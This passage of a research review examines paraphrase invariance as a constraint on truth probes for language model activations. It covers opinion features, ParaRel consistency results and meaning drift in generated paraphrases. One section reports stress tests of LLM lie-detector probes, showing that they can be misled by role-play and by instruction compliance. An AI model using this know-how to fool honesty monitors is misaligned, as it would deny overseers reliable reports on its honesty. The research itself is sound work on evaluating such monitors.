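Wording had the highest score, 16, when each proposition had a single phrasing. With two phrasings it scores at most 8, so the probe tracks opinion instead. The paraphrases have removed the wording shortcut, but the probe is still right only half the time because the opinion is unrelated to truth.

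More plausibly, the person would be right more often than not, say on 80% of the propositions. The best direction then mixes the two features, with a weight of about 0.46 on truth and 0.89 on opinion. On a contrast pair, truth moves the score difference by about 0.9 and opinion by about 2.7, so opinion determines the answer whenever the two conflict. The probe is right 80% of the time, but all its errors are on questions the person gets wrong, where a latent-knowledge probe would be most valuable.

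### Too many directions and too few clusters

The opinion feature is invariant under any rewording. A direction can also appear invariant by chance, because a small set of clusters places few restrictions on a large activation space.

A direction has no spread on a cluster only if it is perpendicular to the differences between the activations of the cluster's phrasings. Five phrasings give four independent differences for the "Yes" half of a cluster and four for the "No" half, so a hundred clusters impose at most 800 conditions. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,296 independent directions with no spread on the training clusters.

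This also weakens the hope that linear probes are too simple to express arbitrary labellings. The 100 clusters contain 1,000 activations. If these are linearly independent, as they can be in 4,096 dimensions, some direction will give them any set of scores one chooses. There is then a linear probe for practically every one of the 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, with a CCS loss as close to zero as one likes and no spread. (Subtracting the average from each half, as CCS does, rules out only the two labellings that give every proposition the same answer.)

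The confidence term in VINC-S gives some protection against this, because many accidental directions would have little variance. But a direction could still vary widely between propositions and happen to vary little within the training clusters. With 5 phrasings per cluster, imposing 4,096 conditions would take at least 512 clusters. With that many clusters, a real truth direction would probably vary somewhat within them too.

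Researchers therefore need to measure invariance on clusters they didn't use for training. One way is to divide the average variance within the new clusters by the variance between their centroids. If a direction was invariant only by chance, this ratio should be much higher on the new clusters than on the training ones. The check would not expose an opinion feature, because its ratio would stay at zero.

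### Personas and other correlates of truth

Experiments from 2026 suggest that features of this kind affect real probes, including ones trained with labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 responses from three models. The models gave half the responses as the ordinary assistant and the other half while playing one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

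Most of the older probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but the false answers could be identified from the prompt alone. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. They also built tests in which the true answer conflicted with something that usually accompanies truth. In one, the prompt gave a character a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it. In another, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the incorrect answer followed it.

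The following are AUROC scores for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta:

| Probe's training data | Both answers after the character's prompt | Character's private belief | Formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.819 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
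| Paired truthful and dishonest chat replies | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe from the same paper | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the formatting test, all but one of the older probes ranked most of the incorrect answers above the correct ones. The exception, built from a single question, scored 0.000 on the private-belief test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* attributes the incorrect rankings to a strong association between truth and compliance with instructions. None of these tests involved rewording, but an answer that follows the instruction still follows it when the question is phrased differently, so a paraphrase constraint would not train a probe to ignore compliance.

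Other results suggest that role-play itself changes a model's representation of truth only slightly. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and applied truth probes to claims that those figures believed but that are now known to be false. On a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones, the training raised these claims' scores by 0.05. For all 15 characters, though, the scores rose relative to those of other false claims on the same topics, which the figures would have rejected.

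Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger shift after emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more generally. The shift was upward by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators. The two papers are not directly comparable, because Sturgeon and colleagues placed the claims in the user's message, while *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used answers that the models had produced. A probe could also show a small average shift and still rank a character's beliefs above other falsehoods.

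Label-free methods face the same problem with ordinary data. Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, the top principal component and several prompting methods on claims that differed in both truth and political leaning. The prompt specified truth, but most methods found the leaning. On online comments, most found toxicity even when the prompt specified a different property. Rewording a claim usually preserves its political leaning, so invariance wouldn't help there. It might help somewhat with toxicity, since rewording can sometimes make an insulting comment polite without changing its main point. It should help most with the punctuation and tense cues that the researchers added to a set of mathematics problems, because paraphrases can vary both.

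### Which replies answer which objections

Supporters of the constraint can accept both the theorem and the counting argument. EleutherAI presented paraphrase invariance as one term among four, not as a definition of truth. If a probe classifies a statement as true in one wording and false in another that means the same thing, at least one classification is wrong. A test that exposes such errors is useful even if many bad probes pass it. This is a good answer to the objection that invariance is insufficient, but it doesn't show that adding the constraint makes a probe more accurate. In the worked example, the constraint only replaced a wording feature with an opinion feature.

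Labels handle the problem of opinions better. When opinion is independent of truth, the mean activations of true and false statements differ only along the truth direction. In the worked example, the supervision term then adds 1 × σ to truth's score and nothing to opinion's, so truth scores higher than opinion once σ is above 5.

This works only if the labelled examples separate truth from opinion. If the person is right about 80% of the labelled statements, the difference-in-means direction contains 0.74 parts truth and 0.67 parts opinion. Because the opinion feature is larger, it moves the score difference by 2.0 and truth moves it by only 1.5. The probe follows the person's mistakes even though every label is correct. (Logistic regression would do better here, because truth alone separates the labels perfectly.)

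The new probe in the stress test supports this reply. Its training data included questions where the prompt told the model to always answer incorrectly, so truth no longer correlated with compliance or with the more likely response. The probe scored at least 0.900 on the role-play data for all three models. Its perfect scores on the extra tests are less impressive, because the researchers designed its training data to remove those same correlations. They also found that with Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three extra tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Truth probably has further correlates that nobody has identified.

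Combining labels with a label-free objective is less dependable. Canavan and colleagues added the CCS loss on the target questions to a supervised loss on easy number comparisons, and the combination only sometimes beat other methods. They did not test more elaborate consistency properties such as paraphrase invariance, so a combination that includes it could do better.

Another reply is that a model may represent only a few invariant features prominently, even though 2¹⁰⁰ labellings survive as mathematical possibilities. Burns suggested in 2022 that researchers could list the features that satisfy the consistency conditions and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. This addresses the counting argument, and it also addresses the problem of too many directions if paired with a test on new clusters. Schouten and Bloem's results are somewhat encouraging, since the truth signal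 appeared in the second or fourth principal component when the first did not capture it.

Farquhar and colleagues disagreed that there would be few such features, because models can represent the beliefs of many different people. Neither side has counted the features. Truth may also not be prominent enough to be among the features these methods find. On DBpedia with the inserted words, the label-free methods performed near chance on T5-11B, although logistic regression solved the task.

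*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case with a different label-free method, which uses prompts instead of probes. The researchers built pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model this rule. The method did no better than random guessing.

Labels can help researchers choose between the features on a list only if those features disagree on some of the labeled questions. If an expert is right about everything people can check, a direction for the expert's opinion and a direction for truth will fit the labels equally well, but they may still differ on questions nobody can label.

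## How consistently language models answer paraphrased factual questions

Paraphrase invariance makes most sense if a model has one belief behind many wordings, because otherwise a probe has nothing constant to detect. Researchers can test this indirectly by asking a model the same factual question in several wordings and comparing the answers. Differing answers could still come from a single unchanged belief, but they make it less certain that the model has one.

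### ParaRel

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a benchmark that measures how consistently models answer paraphrased factual questions. Models fill in the blank in sentences such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". A model is inconsistent if it answers "Showtime" to one and "NBC" to the other.

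ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a country's capital. The researchers started with one existing pattern per relation and added the correct paraphrases from an automatically generated collection. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences linking known pairs of subject and answer, and wrote further patterns themselves. Two more experts corrected the list and discarded any pattern they couldn't agree on. Graduate students who checked a sample agreed with the intended label 95.5% of the time on 156 pairs meant to be paraphrases, and 98.3% of the time on 61 pairs that weren't. Differences in meaning between the paraphrases therefore can't explain much of the inconsistency in models' answers.

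The benchmark's main measure is pairwise consistency, the share of pairs of phrasings that get the same answer. With n phrasings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five phrasings make 10. If a model answers "Edinburgh" to four of them and "London" to the fifth, 4 × 3/2 = 6 pairs agree, so pairwise consistency is 60% even though 80% of the answers are the same.

An average consistency of 60% could mean that, for every fact, the model gives the same answer to four of five paraphrases and a different answer to the fifth. It could also mean that the model is perfectly consistent on 60% of facts and gives five different answers on each of the others. A probe would have a dominant answer to look for on every fact in the first case, but on only 60% of facts in the second.

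Elazar and colleagues measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer per subject. They tested versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are early language models that predict missing words. The models chose from a list of possible answers, which made the task easier, but the most consistent model, BERT-large, still reached only 61.1% consistency. It was right on 48.1% of facts in the original wording and on 29.5% in every wording.

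BERT-large's consistency varied widely by topic, at 92% for capital cities and 44% for who owns what. A truth probe tested only on capitals would therefore be tested where the assumption that the model has a single belief holds best. Consistency was 65.2% for facts that the model got right in at least one wording and 48.1% for facts it never got right. Some inconsistency probably comes from guessing, in which case the model has no belief for a probe to recover.

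The researchers also tried to make BERT-base, a smaller model, more consistent through training. They penalised it when its probabilities for the possible answers differed between two phrasings, and combined this with ordinary fill-in-the-blank training on the same patterns. After training on three relations, the model's consistency on 25 others rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts it got right in every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Ordinary training without the penalty reached 60.9% consistency, so the penalty accounts for about half the gain.

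With the penalty alone, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. The model had moved towards giving the same answer regardless of the facts, like a probe that satisfies paraphrase invariance by giving everything the same score.

### Model size, retrieval and sentence form

ParaRel listed more than one answer for some questions, such as both Sony and Nintendo for the maker of the SNES-CD. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, removed such duplicates and dropped the relation for official languages. Their corrected version, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

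Larger models were more consistent, but not by much. Consistency rose from 67% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA to 71% for the 65-billion-parameter version, or about one percentage point per doubling in size. Atlas, a model that retrieves Wikipedia passages before answering, reached 74% with only 330 million parameters and 77% with 880 million. Atlas and LLaMA were trained on different data, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

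Atlas can retrieve different passages for different wordings of a question. To remove that source of inconsistency, Hagström and colleagues gave the smaller Atlas the same relevant passages for every wording. Its consistency rose only to 79%, so about a fifth of the paired wordings still produced different answers.

Sentence form affected every model. Inserting names into fixed patterns sometimes produces awkward English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and the models performed worse on it. The scoring also created some apparent contradictions. The list of possible birthplaces includes both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model that answers "Glasgow" to one wording and "Scotland" to another counts as inconsistent, even though both can be true.

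Measured consistency also depends on the choice of paraphrases. For *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write ParaTrex, a set of 1,526 patterns for 40 relations, including some of at most seven words and some of more than 15. Eleven people checked a sample and accepted 92% of the intended paraphrases. After light training on facts in a single wording, BERT-large was 65.2% consistent on ParaRel but 53.4% on the more varied ParaTrex. Imperfect paraphrases may account for part of the difference.

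UniArk is a training method that combines a model's predictions for a sentence with its predictions for the same sentence preceded by "It is true that" or "It is false that". It also discourages the model from guessing an answer from the sentence pattern alone. It raised BERT-large's consistency to 71.3% on ParaRel and 62.9% on ParaTrex. Adding up to five real paraphrases to training raised these figures by less than one point.

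### Newer models

Average accuracy usually changes little when researchers reword a benchmark, but individual answers change much more. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. On average, the models gave two or more different answers to 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

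*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports a smaller test on ARC, a set of school science questions. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each answered about 600 questions that the other had reworded. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. Most changes were from right to wrong, but some were from wrong to right. Some paraphrases added or omitted information, which accounts for part of the drop.

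*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) controlled the paraphrases more strictly. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them and checked that they asked for the same information, and a separate model checked that each paraphrase and its original implied each other. People agreed with these checks on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. The study tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, with random sampling switched off so that the same wording would always get the same answer.

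On SimpleQA, a hard set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of questions correctly in their original wording and 37.4% on average across wordings. It answered only 25.0% correctly in every wording. The table compares this result with others, and its last column divides the share of facts a model got right in every wording by the share it got right in the original one.

| Model | Benchmark | Right in original wording | Right in every wording | Share that stayed right |
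|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | ParaRel | 48.1% | 29.5% | 61% |
| LLaMA 65B | ParaRel* | 75% | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 19.8% | 7.6% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 69.8% | 85% |

These benchmarks differ in difficulty and number of wordings, and only ParaRel gives the model a list of possible answers. Still, inconsistency seems to have shrunk on questions that models mostly answer correctly, while it remains large on obscure facts. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the strongest current models may do better.

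Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help with obscure facts. Averaged over all four benchmarks, larger Qwen3 models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned first. But Faghih and colleagues also measured how often the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across paraphrases. For Qwen3 32B, reasoning reduced this rate from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA and increased it from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA. (The sets of questions differed somewhat between the runs.)

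Some of this inconsistency is about whether a model attempts an answer, rather than what it believes. For the factual benchmarks, the researchers labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong dates count as agreement, while a wrong date and "I don't know" count as disagreement. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 received more than one label on 47% of SimpleQA questions, although it was right on only about 1% of them. Most of its inconsistency must therefore have been about whether to attempt an answer.

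### Consistently wrong answers

A model can also be consistent and wrong. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show. A program that always gave the most common answer for a relation would score 100% on consistency and 23.1% on accuracy. *RoParQ* (2025) measures consistency by how much accuracy varies across three wordings of a question, so a model that gets all three wrong counts as perfectly consistent.

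Lunardi and colleagues found the same pattern across models. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (0.79). Consistency is therefore a better sign of knowledge in larger models than in smaller ones.

If a model believes a false claim however it is worded, a paraphrase-invariant probe could score that claim as true every time. This score would be correct if the probe is meant to detect what the model believes, but not if it is meant to detect whether the claim is true.

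### Two readings of an inconsistent answer

If a model answers a factual question correctly in four of five wordings, it may have stored a single fact that it expresses inconsistently. The fifth wording might make the model less likely to answer, or make another word a more natural continuation. The fact would still be present in the activations, and a paraphrase-invariant probe could recover it by ignoring whatever the wording changed.

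On the other reading, the model has learned separate associations between phrasings and answers instead of a single fact, and one of those associations is wrong. If its internal degree of belief is 0.9 for four wordings and 0.1 for the fifth, the average is 0.74. A probe constrained to output 0.74 for all five would misdescribe the model's state for each wording.

Yang and colleagues describe a model that correctly named Finnish as the official language of Vesanto, a Finnish municipality, but could answer "It" when the pattern changed. Since "It" doesn't name another language, this looks like uneven expression rather than a rival belief. BERT-large answered "Nissan" when asked who "produced" the Nissan Livina Geniss, but "Renault" in two patterns that used "created", which looks more like an association with a particular word.

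Yang and colleagues proposed that such associations might form when one phrasing of a relation is much more common than others in the training text. The model is then trained mostly to predict the fact in that phrasing and may learn the others poorly.

Faghih and colleagues favour the view that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it inconsistently. They treat one correct answer among the paraphrases as strong evidence of this knowledge, because a lucky guess is unlikely when there are so many possible answers. This is a reasonable argument against guessing, but it doesn't show that the model stores one fact for all wordings, because an association specific to one phrasing would also produce one correct answer.

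Their results also count against the simplest version of uneven expression, in which every wording has the same independent chance of bringing out a known fact. Suppose GPT-4.1 knew 44% of the SimpleQA answers and each wording had an 85% chance of eliciting them. Its average accuracy would be 37.4%, as observed, but taking the most common result across nine wordings would raise it to almost 44%. In practice, this raised accuracy to only 38.4%. The failures must therefore be concentrated on particular facts that few wordings bring out. Pooling the model's answers won't recover those facts, even if the model has stored them.

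### Evidence that would separate the readings

Better evidence that models store facts they don't express comes from studies that don't rely on paraphrases alone. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95% to 98% of the facts tested but fail to recall 26% to 34% of them directly, or 11% to 12% with reasoning. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes earlier work in which models ranked a correct answer first but failed to generate it even after extensive sampling. These results show that a model has often stored a fact even when it answers wrongly, but they don't show that every wording of a question leads to the same stored fact.

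Wording can also determine which of two available answers a model gives. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted a fact they had memorised. Changing only the question's phrasing shifted the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. The preference for one answer over the other could be read mainly from the models' late layers, which suggests that the choice happens close to the output. Paraphrasing might work differently when the prompt contains no contradictory information.

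A direct test would compare a model's internal states across several wordings of the same question. If they encode the correct answer even when the output is wrong, the model represents a stable fact but outputs it inconsistently. If the encoded answer changes with the wording, there is no stable fact for a probe to recover.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports such a test on a counting task, using Llama-3.2-3B and five wordings of the instruction. The correct count was 10. For two wordings, the internal state before a late layer encoded 10, but the model answered 10 for one and 14 for the other. For the other three, the state encoded 8, and the model answered 8 twice and 10 once. Both kinds of inconsistency appeared in one model on one task. Counting isn't factual recall, but the result suggests that researchers may have to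 settle the question case by case.

Another test compares the internal components that produce the answer under each wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identified the connections that mattered most when models rated or compared sentences, then repeated the analysis with reworded instructions. In one case the two sets overlapped by 74.9%, compared with 65% to 70% for two halves of the original data and under 5% by chance. A similar overlap for factual questions would suggest that paraphrases share a mechanism, though that mechanism could still retrieve different answers.

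Researchers could also change a fact using one wording and check whether the model's answers to other wordings change. *User as Engram* (2026) ran a similar test, writing four new facts into a small model, each in a single phrasing. The model answered 10 of 20 paraphrases correctly, mostly those that ended in the same words as the original phrasing. When each fact was written in all five of its paraphrases, the model answered all 20 correctly. This shows that a model can hold facts it recalls only in some wordings, but the pattern may come from the method of insertion. Facts learned from thousands of varied sentences may generalise better.

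## Whether generated paraphrases keep the meaning

Paraphrase invariance assumes that the statements in a cluster are either all true or all false. Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, because writing thousands by hand takes too long. A generated paraphrase can read naturally but differ in meaning from the original, which researchers call meaning drift. If drift reverses the truth value of one statement in a cluster, a probe that gives every statement in the cluster the same score must misclassify at least one of them.

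### How rewording changes truth value

A small edit can make a true statement false. Each row below pairs a true statement with a false rewording that a careless paraphraser could easily produce.

| What changed | Original | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | Most birds can fly. | Birds can all fly. |
| Scope of "not" | Not all snakes are venomous. | All snakes are not venomous. |
| Hedge | Penicillin can cause a rash. | Taking penicillin will give you a rash. |
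| Date | Pluto was classed as a planet in 2000. | Pluto is classed as a planet. |
| Added detail | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Canberra has been the capital of Australia since 1901. |
| Lost detail | Water boils at about 70 °C at the top of Mount Everest. | Water boils at about 70 °C. |

Some readers take the second snake sentence to mean that no snake is venomous, and others take it to mean that some snakes aren't, so two careful checkers could disagree about it.

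Drift can also make a false statement true. For example, adding "Some people think that" to the false statement "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" makes it true. Hedges are one of the surface shortcuts in TruthfulQA, so a paraphraser that adds or drops them can change the truth value and the shortcut together.

Some changes of meaning don't affect truth. Dropping a detail from a true statement leaves it true if the shorter sentence follows from the longer one. For example, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" implies that the tower opened at some point. The Everest example is different because the dropped words limited the claim.

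*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) breaks paraphrasing down into specific edits, such as reordering clauses, adjusting scope or changing polarity (whether a sentence is positive or negative). Recording which edit produced each paraphrase would help researchers decide what to check, since adjusting scope is more likely to change the meaning than reordering clauses.

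### Replacing a name with a description

"Paris hosted the 1900 Summer Olympics" and "Édith Piaf's birthplace hosted the 1900 Summer Olympics" are both true, because Piaf was born in Paris. But someone who doesn't know where she was born could reasonably be sure of the first and doubt the second. Suppose this person is 95% sure that Paris hosted the games, thinks there is a 40% chance that Piaf was born there, and thinks it very unlikely that any other place she might have been born hosted them. Their confidence in the second sentence should be about 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.

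The argument from coherence therefore doesn't require equal scores for these two sentences, but the argument from data augmentation still does, because the substitution preserves truth value. Such pairs could help train a probe to detect truth, but they would be bad training data for a probe meant to detect what the model believes. Even for a truth probe, there may be no direction that scores the two sentences alike if the model doesn't connect Piaf's birthplace with Paris.

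In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) compared plain paraphrases with indirect references on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o wrote both versions of each question. The indirect version described the main people or things through a related property or event instead of naming them.

| Model | Original | Plain paraphrase | Indirect reference |
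|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Plain paraphrasing lowered average accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and indirect reference lowered it by only another 1.9, or about 11 answers out of 600. Two models did better on the indirect versions than on the plain ones. The study therefore gives little evidence that indirect reference is harder for models than plain paraphrasing, though the answer options may have helped models work out what the indirect descriptions referred to.

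Reddy M and Karmakar report no human check of the reworded questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which may point to a problem with the test setup. The drop for indirect reference also depends on how they average the results. It is 7.0 points when they average by model, but 11.5 when they average by subject, because accuracy on the original questions is then 66.0%.

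Accuracy on indirect references fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but by only 2.1 in history. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the large drops to memorised wording, because questions from related subjects often appeared online. Another possible explanation is that the paraphrases changed the meaning, since changing one detail of a legal case can change the correct answer.

### Training a model to write difficult paraphrases

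In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to answer it wrongly. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. The main version started from Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

A second model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each paraphrase was equivalent to the original, and those that weren't received no credit. It was instructed to reject any paraphrase that added a condition or changed a person, time, place, number or relationship. The instructions also required the main entities to appear explicitly, which should exclude most descriptions like "Édith Piaf's birthplace".

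The first of two training stages rewarded paraphrases that passed the judge and differed from other candidates for the same question. The second used questions that Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly, and rewarded only equivalent paraphrases that made the model give a wrong or inexact answer.

Yu and colleagues compared the resulting model with other generators on TruthfulQA. Their diversity measure is higher when paraphrases of the same question have less in common.

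| Generator | Judged equivalent | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.68% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.28% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.71% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.03% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.41% | 0.88 |
| Hallucination-R1, first stage only | 80.37% | 0.86 |
| Hallucination-R1, both stages | 87.46% | 0.93 |

Qwen3-8B kept the meaning mostly by writing near copies, which are of little use for paraphrase invariance because the penalty can only act on wording features that vary within a cluster. Qwen2.5-3B varied the wording much more, but the judge rejected over a third of its paraphrases. The two largest generators combined high equivalence with high diversity, so the trade-off between them may mainly affect small models. However, DeepSeek-V3 was judging its own paraphrases, and another comparison in the same paper gives 93.17% for Qwen2.5-32B.

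The second stage raised the equivalence rate from 80.37% to 87.46%, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, which had also supplied the training reward. Two other judge models accepted 83.72% and 85.82% of the final generator's paraphrases. Graduate students accepted 83.00% of a sample of 500 pairs, with at least three people voting on each. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the generator learning what DeepSeek-V3 accepts.

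Yu and colleagues then measured how often a paraphrase made a model fail a question it had first answered correctly. They counted a failure only if the judge had accepted the paraphrase. GPT-5 failed on 4.5% to 9.9% of questions when given one paraphrase, depending on the dataset and the size of the generator. With five paraphrases, it failed at least one of them on 11.9% to 26.0% of questions. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse on TruthfulQA, failing on 55.06% of questions with one paraphrase and failing at least one of five on 87.04%.

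Judging errors could explain much of GPT-5's failure rate but little of Llama's. Suppose 5 in every 100 paraphrases pass the judge despite asking something different, and both models' answers to all of them count as wrong. Those errors would account for 5 points of GPT-5's highest single-paraphrase failure rate on TruthfulQA, 6.2%, but only 5 of Llama's 55 points. The 4.5-point gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the students' makes this plausible. It doesn't show how many bad paraphrases passed, because the comparison gives only overall rates, not agreement on each pair.

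The training reward could also make this problem worse. A paraphrase that changes the question in a way the judge misses is likely to produce a wrong answer and so earn a high reward. The generator's prompt also suggested double negatives and nested clauses, which make scope errors more likely.

Yu and colleagues argue that the failures reflect real instability rather than drift in the paraphrases' meaning. They found that paraphrases that caused errors were similar in length and grammatical complexity to those that didn't, so neither property is likely to explain the errors. But a paraphrase that changes a question's meaning can be as short and simple as one that keeps it. The correct answer to one question was "Greek", but a paraphrase led the model to answer "film". This error seems more likely to come from misreading the question than from a different belief about the language.

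In the three examples examined layer by layer, the model's preference for the correct answer over the wrong one changed mostly in the later layers. If this pattern is general, a probe on middle layers might give two wordings similar scores even when the model's answers to them differ. But small differences in earlier layers could also mean that the model had not yet begun to select an answer.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on accepted paraphrases paired with the correct answers. On new paraphrases from the same generator, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.08% to 16.93% on SimpleQuestions, the source of the training data, and from 3.79% to 8.06% on PopQA, another factual dataset. The share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.33% to 35.44% on SimpleQuestions and from 24.32% to 23.03% on PopQA, so the model became more consistent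 without recalling more facts.

The model made similar gains on paraphrases from three other generators, so it did not simply learn one generator's style. But Yu and colleagues don't report results for a version fine-tuned only on the original questions, so some of the gain may come from extra training on this kind of question.

### What drift costs the constraint

The earlier two-feature example can show how much drift harms a probe. The truth feature was +1 or −1, and it scored 4 when every paraphrase kept its truth value. Suppose instead that a share f of the phrasings in each cluster has the opposite truth value.

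Averaging over a cluster then gives ±(1 − 2f) instead of ±1, so the confidence and consistency terms of VINC-S together fall from 4 to 4(1 − 2f)². The truth scores within a cluster also disagree. Their variance is 4f(1 − f) in each half of the contrast pair, which makes the total spread 8f(1 − f). With the first three weights at 1 and no labels, truth scores

4(1 − 2f)² − 8f(1 − f) = 4 − 24f(1 − f)

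If a tenth of each cluster flips, the score is 2.56 − 0.72 = 1.84, less than half the original. It becomes negative when f exceeds about 21%. The truth direction still classifies every statement correctly, but its score falls because the method treats true and false statements as paraphrases of each other.

A paraphrase that changes a statement's truth may leave a coarser feature unchanged. Suppose the activations also encode whether an answer fits a familiar association, such as "Canberra" with "capital of Australia". Adding "since 1901" to the claim that Canberra is the capital makes it false but leaves the association intact. If this feature is +0.7 or −0.7, flips sign within each contrast pair, and is independent of truth, it scores 4 × 0.7² = 1.96 however many paraphrases change the meaning in this way.

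| Share of each cluster that flips | Truth, averaging only | Truth, with the penalty | Coarser feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.96 |
| 5% | 3.24 | 2.86 | 1.96 |
| 10% | 2.56 | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| 20% | 1.44 | 0.16 | 1.96 |
| 25% | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.96 |

At 10% drift, averaging alone still selects truth, but adding the invariance penalty makes the probe select the coarser feature. In this example, the penalty lowers the drift the method can tolerate from 15% to about 9%.

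Drift does less harm when concentrated in a few clusters. If half the phrasings flip in a fifth of the clusters and none flip elsewhere, the overall rate is still 10%, but truth scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2.8. Labels also help, as they did against the opinion feature, but they help less if each paraphrase is given its original's label. A tenth of the labels are then wrong, and the supervision term adds only 0.64σ to truth's score instead of σ.

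The share of generated paraphrases that flip the truth value, f, is probably smaller than the rejection rates, because many paraphrases that change the meaning keep the same truth value. For a truth probe, the most useful check is whether the paraphrase and the original have the same truth value.

### Comparing the safeguards

Expert-written templates, like those in ParaRel, let researchers check a few hundred sentence patterns and then fill them with thousands of facts. Templates work best for simple relations such as capitals and birthplaces, and offer less variety than free paraphrasing.

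The simplest filters for free paraphrases measure how similar two texts are, but similar wording is a poor guide to meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share most of their words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They produced the difficult pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, and human raters judged which were paraphrases. Existing models scored below 40%, but adding PAWS to their training data raised this to 85%. *ParaFusion* (2024) describes a considerable part of PAWS as noisy, but the labelled part as high quality.

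*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) explains the low scores. In an earlier collection of question pairs, pairs that shared many words were usually paraphrases, so models learned to rely on shared words. BERT scored about 91.3% on that collection and 32.2% on PAWS. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) covers the opposite case, real paraphrases that share as few words as possible. Such paraphrases would be especially useful in a paraphrase cluster, but a filter based on shared words would reject them.

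Word swaps also provide a control for probes. "Australia is larger than India" and "India is larger than Australia" contain the same words, but only the first is true. A probe that gives both sentences similar scores may be stable under paraphrase only because it ignores much of the meaning.

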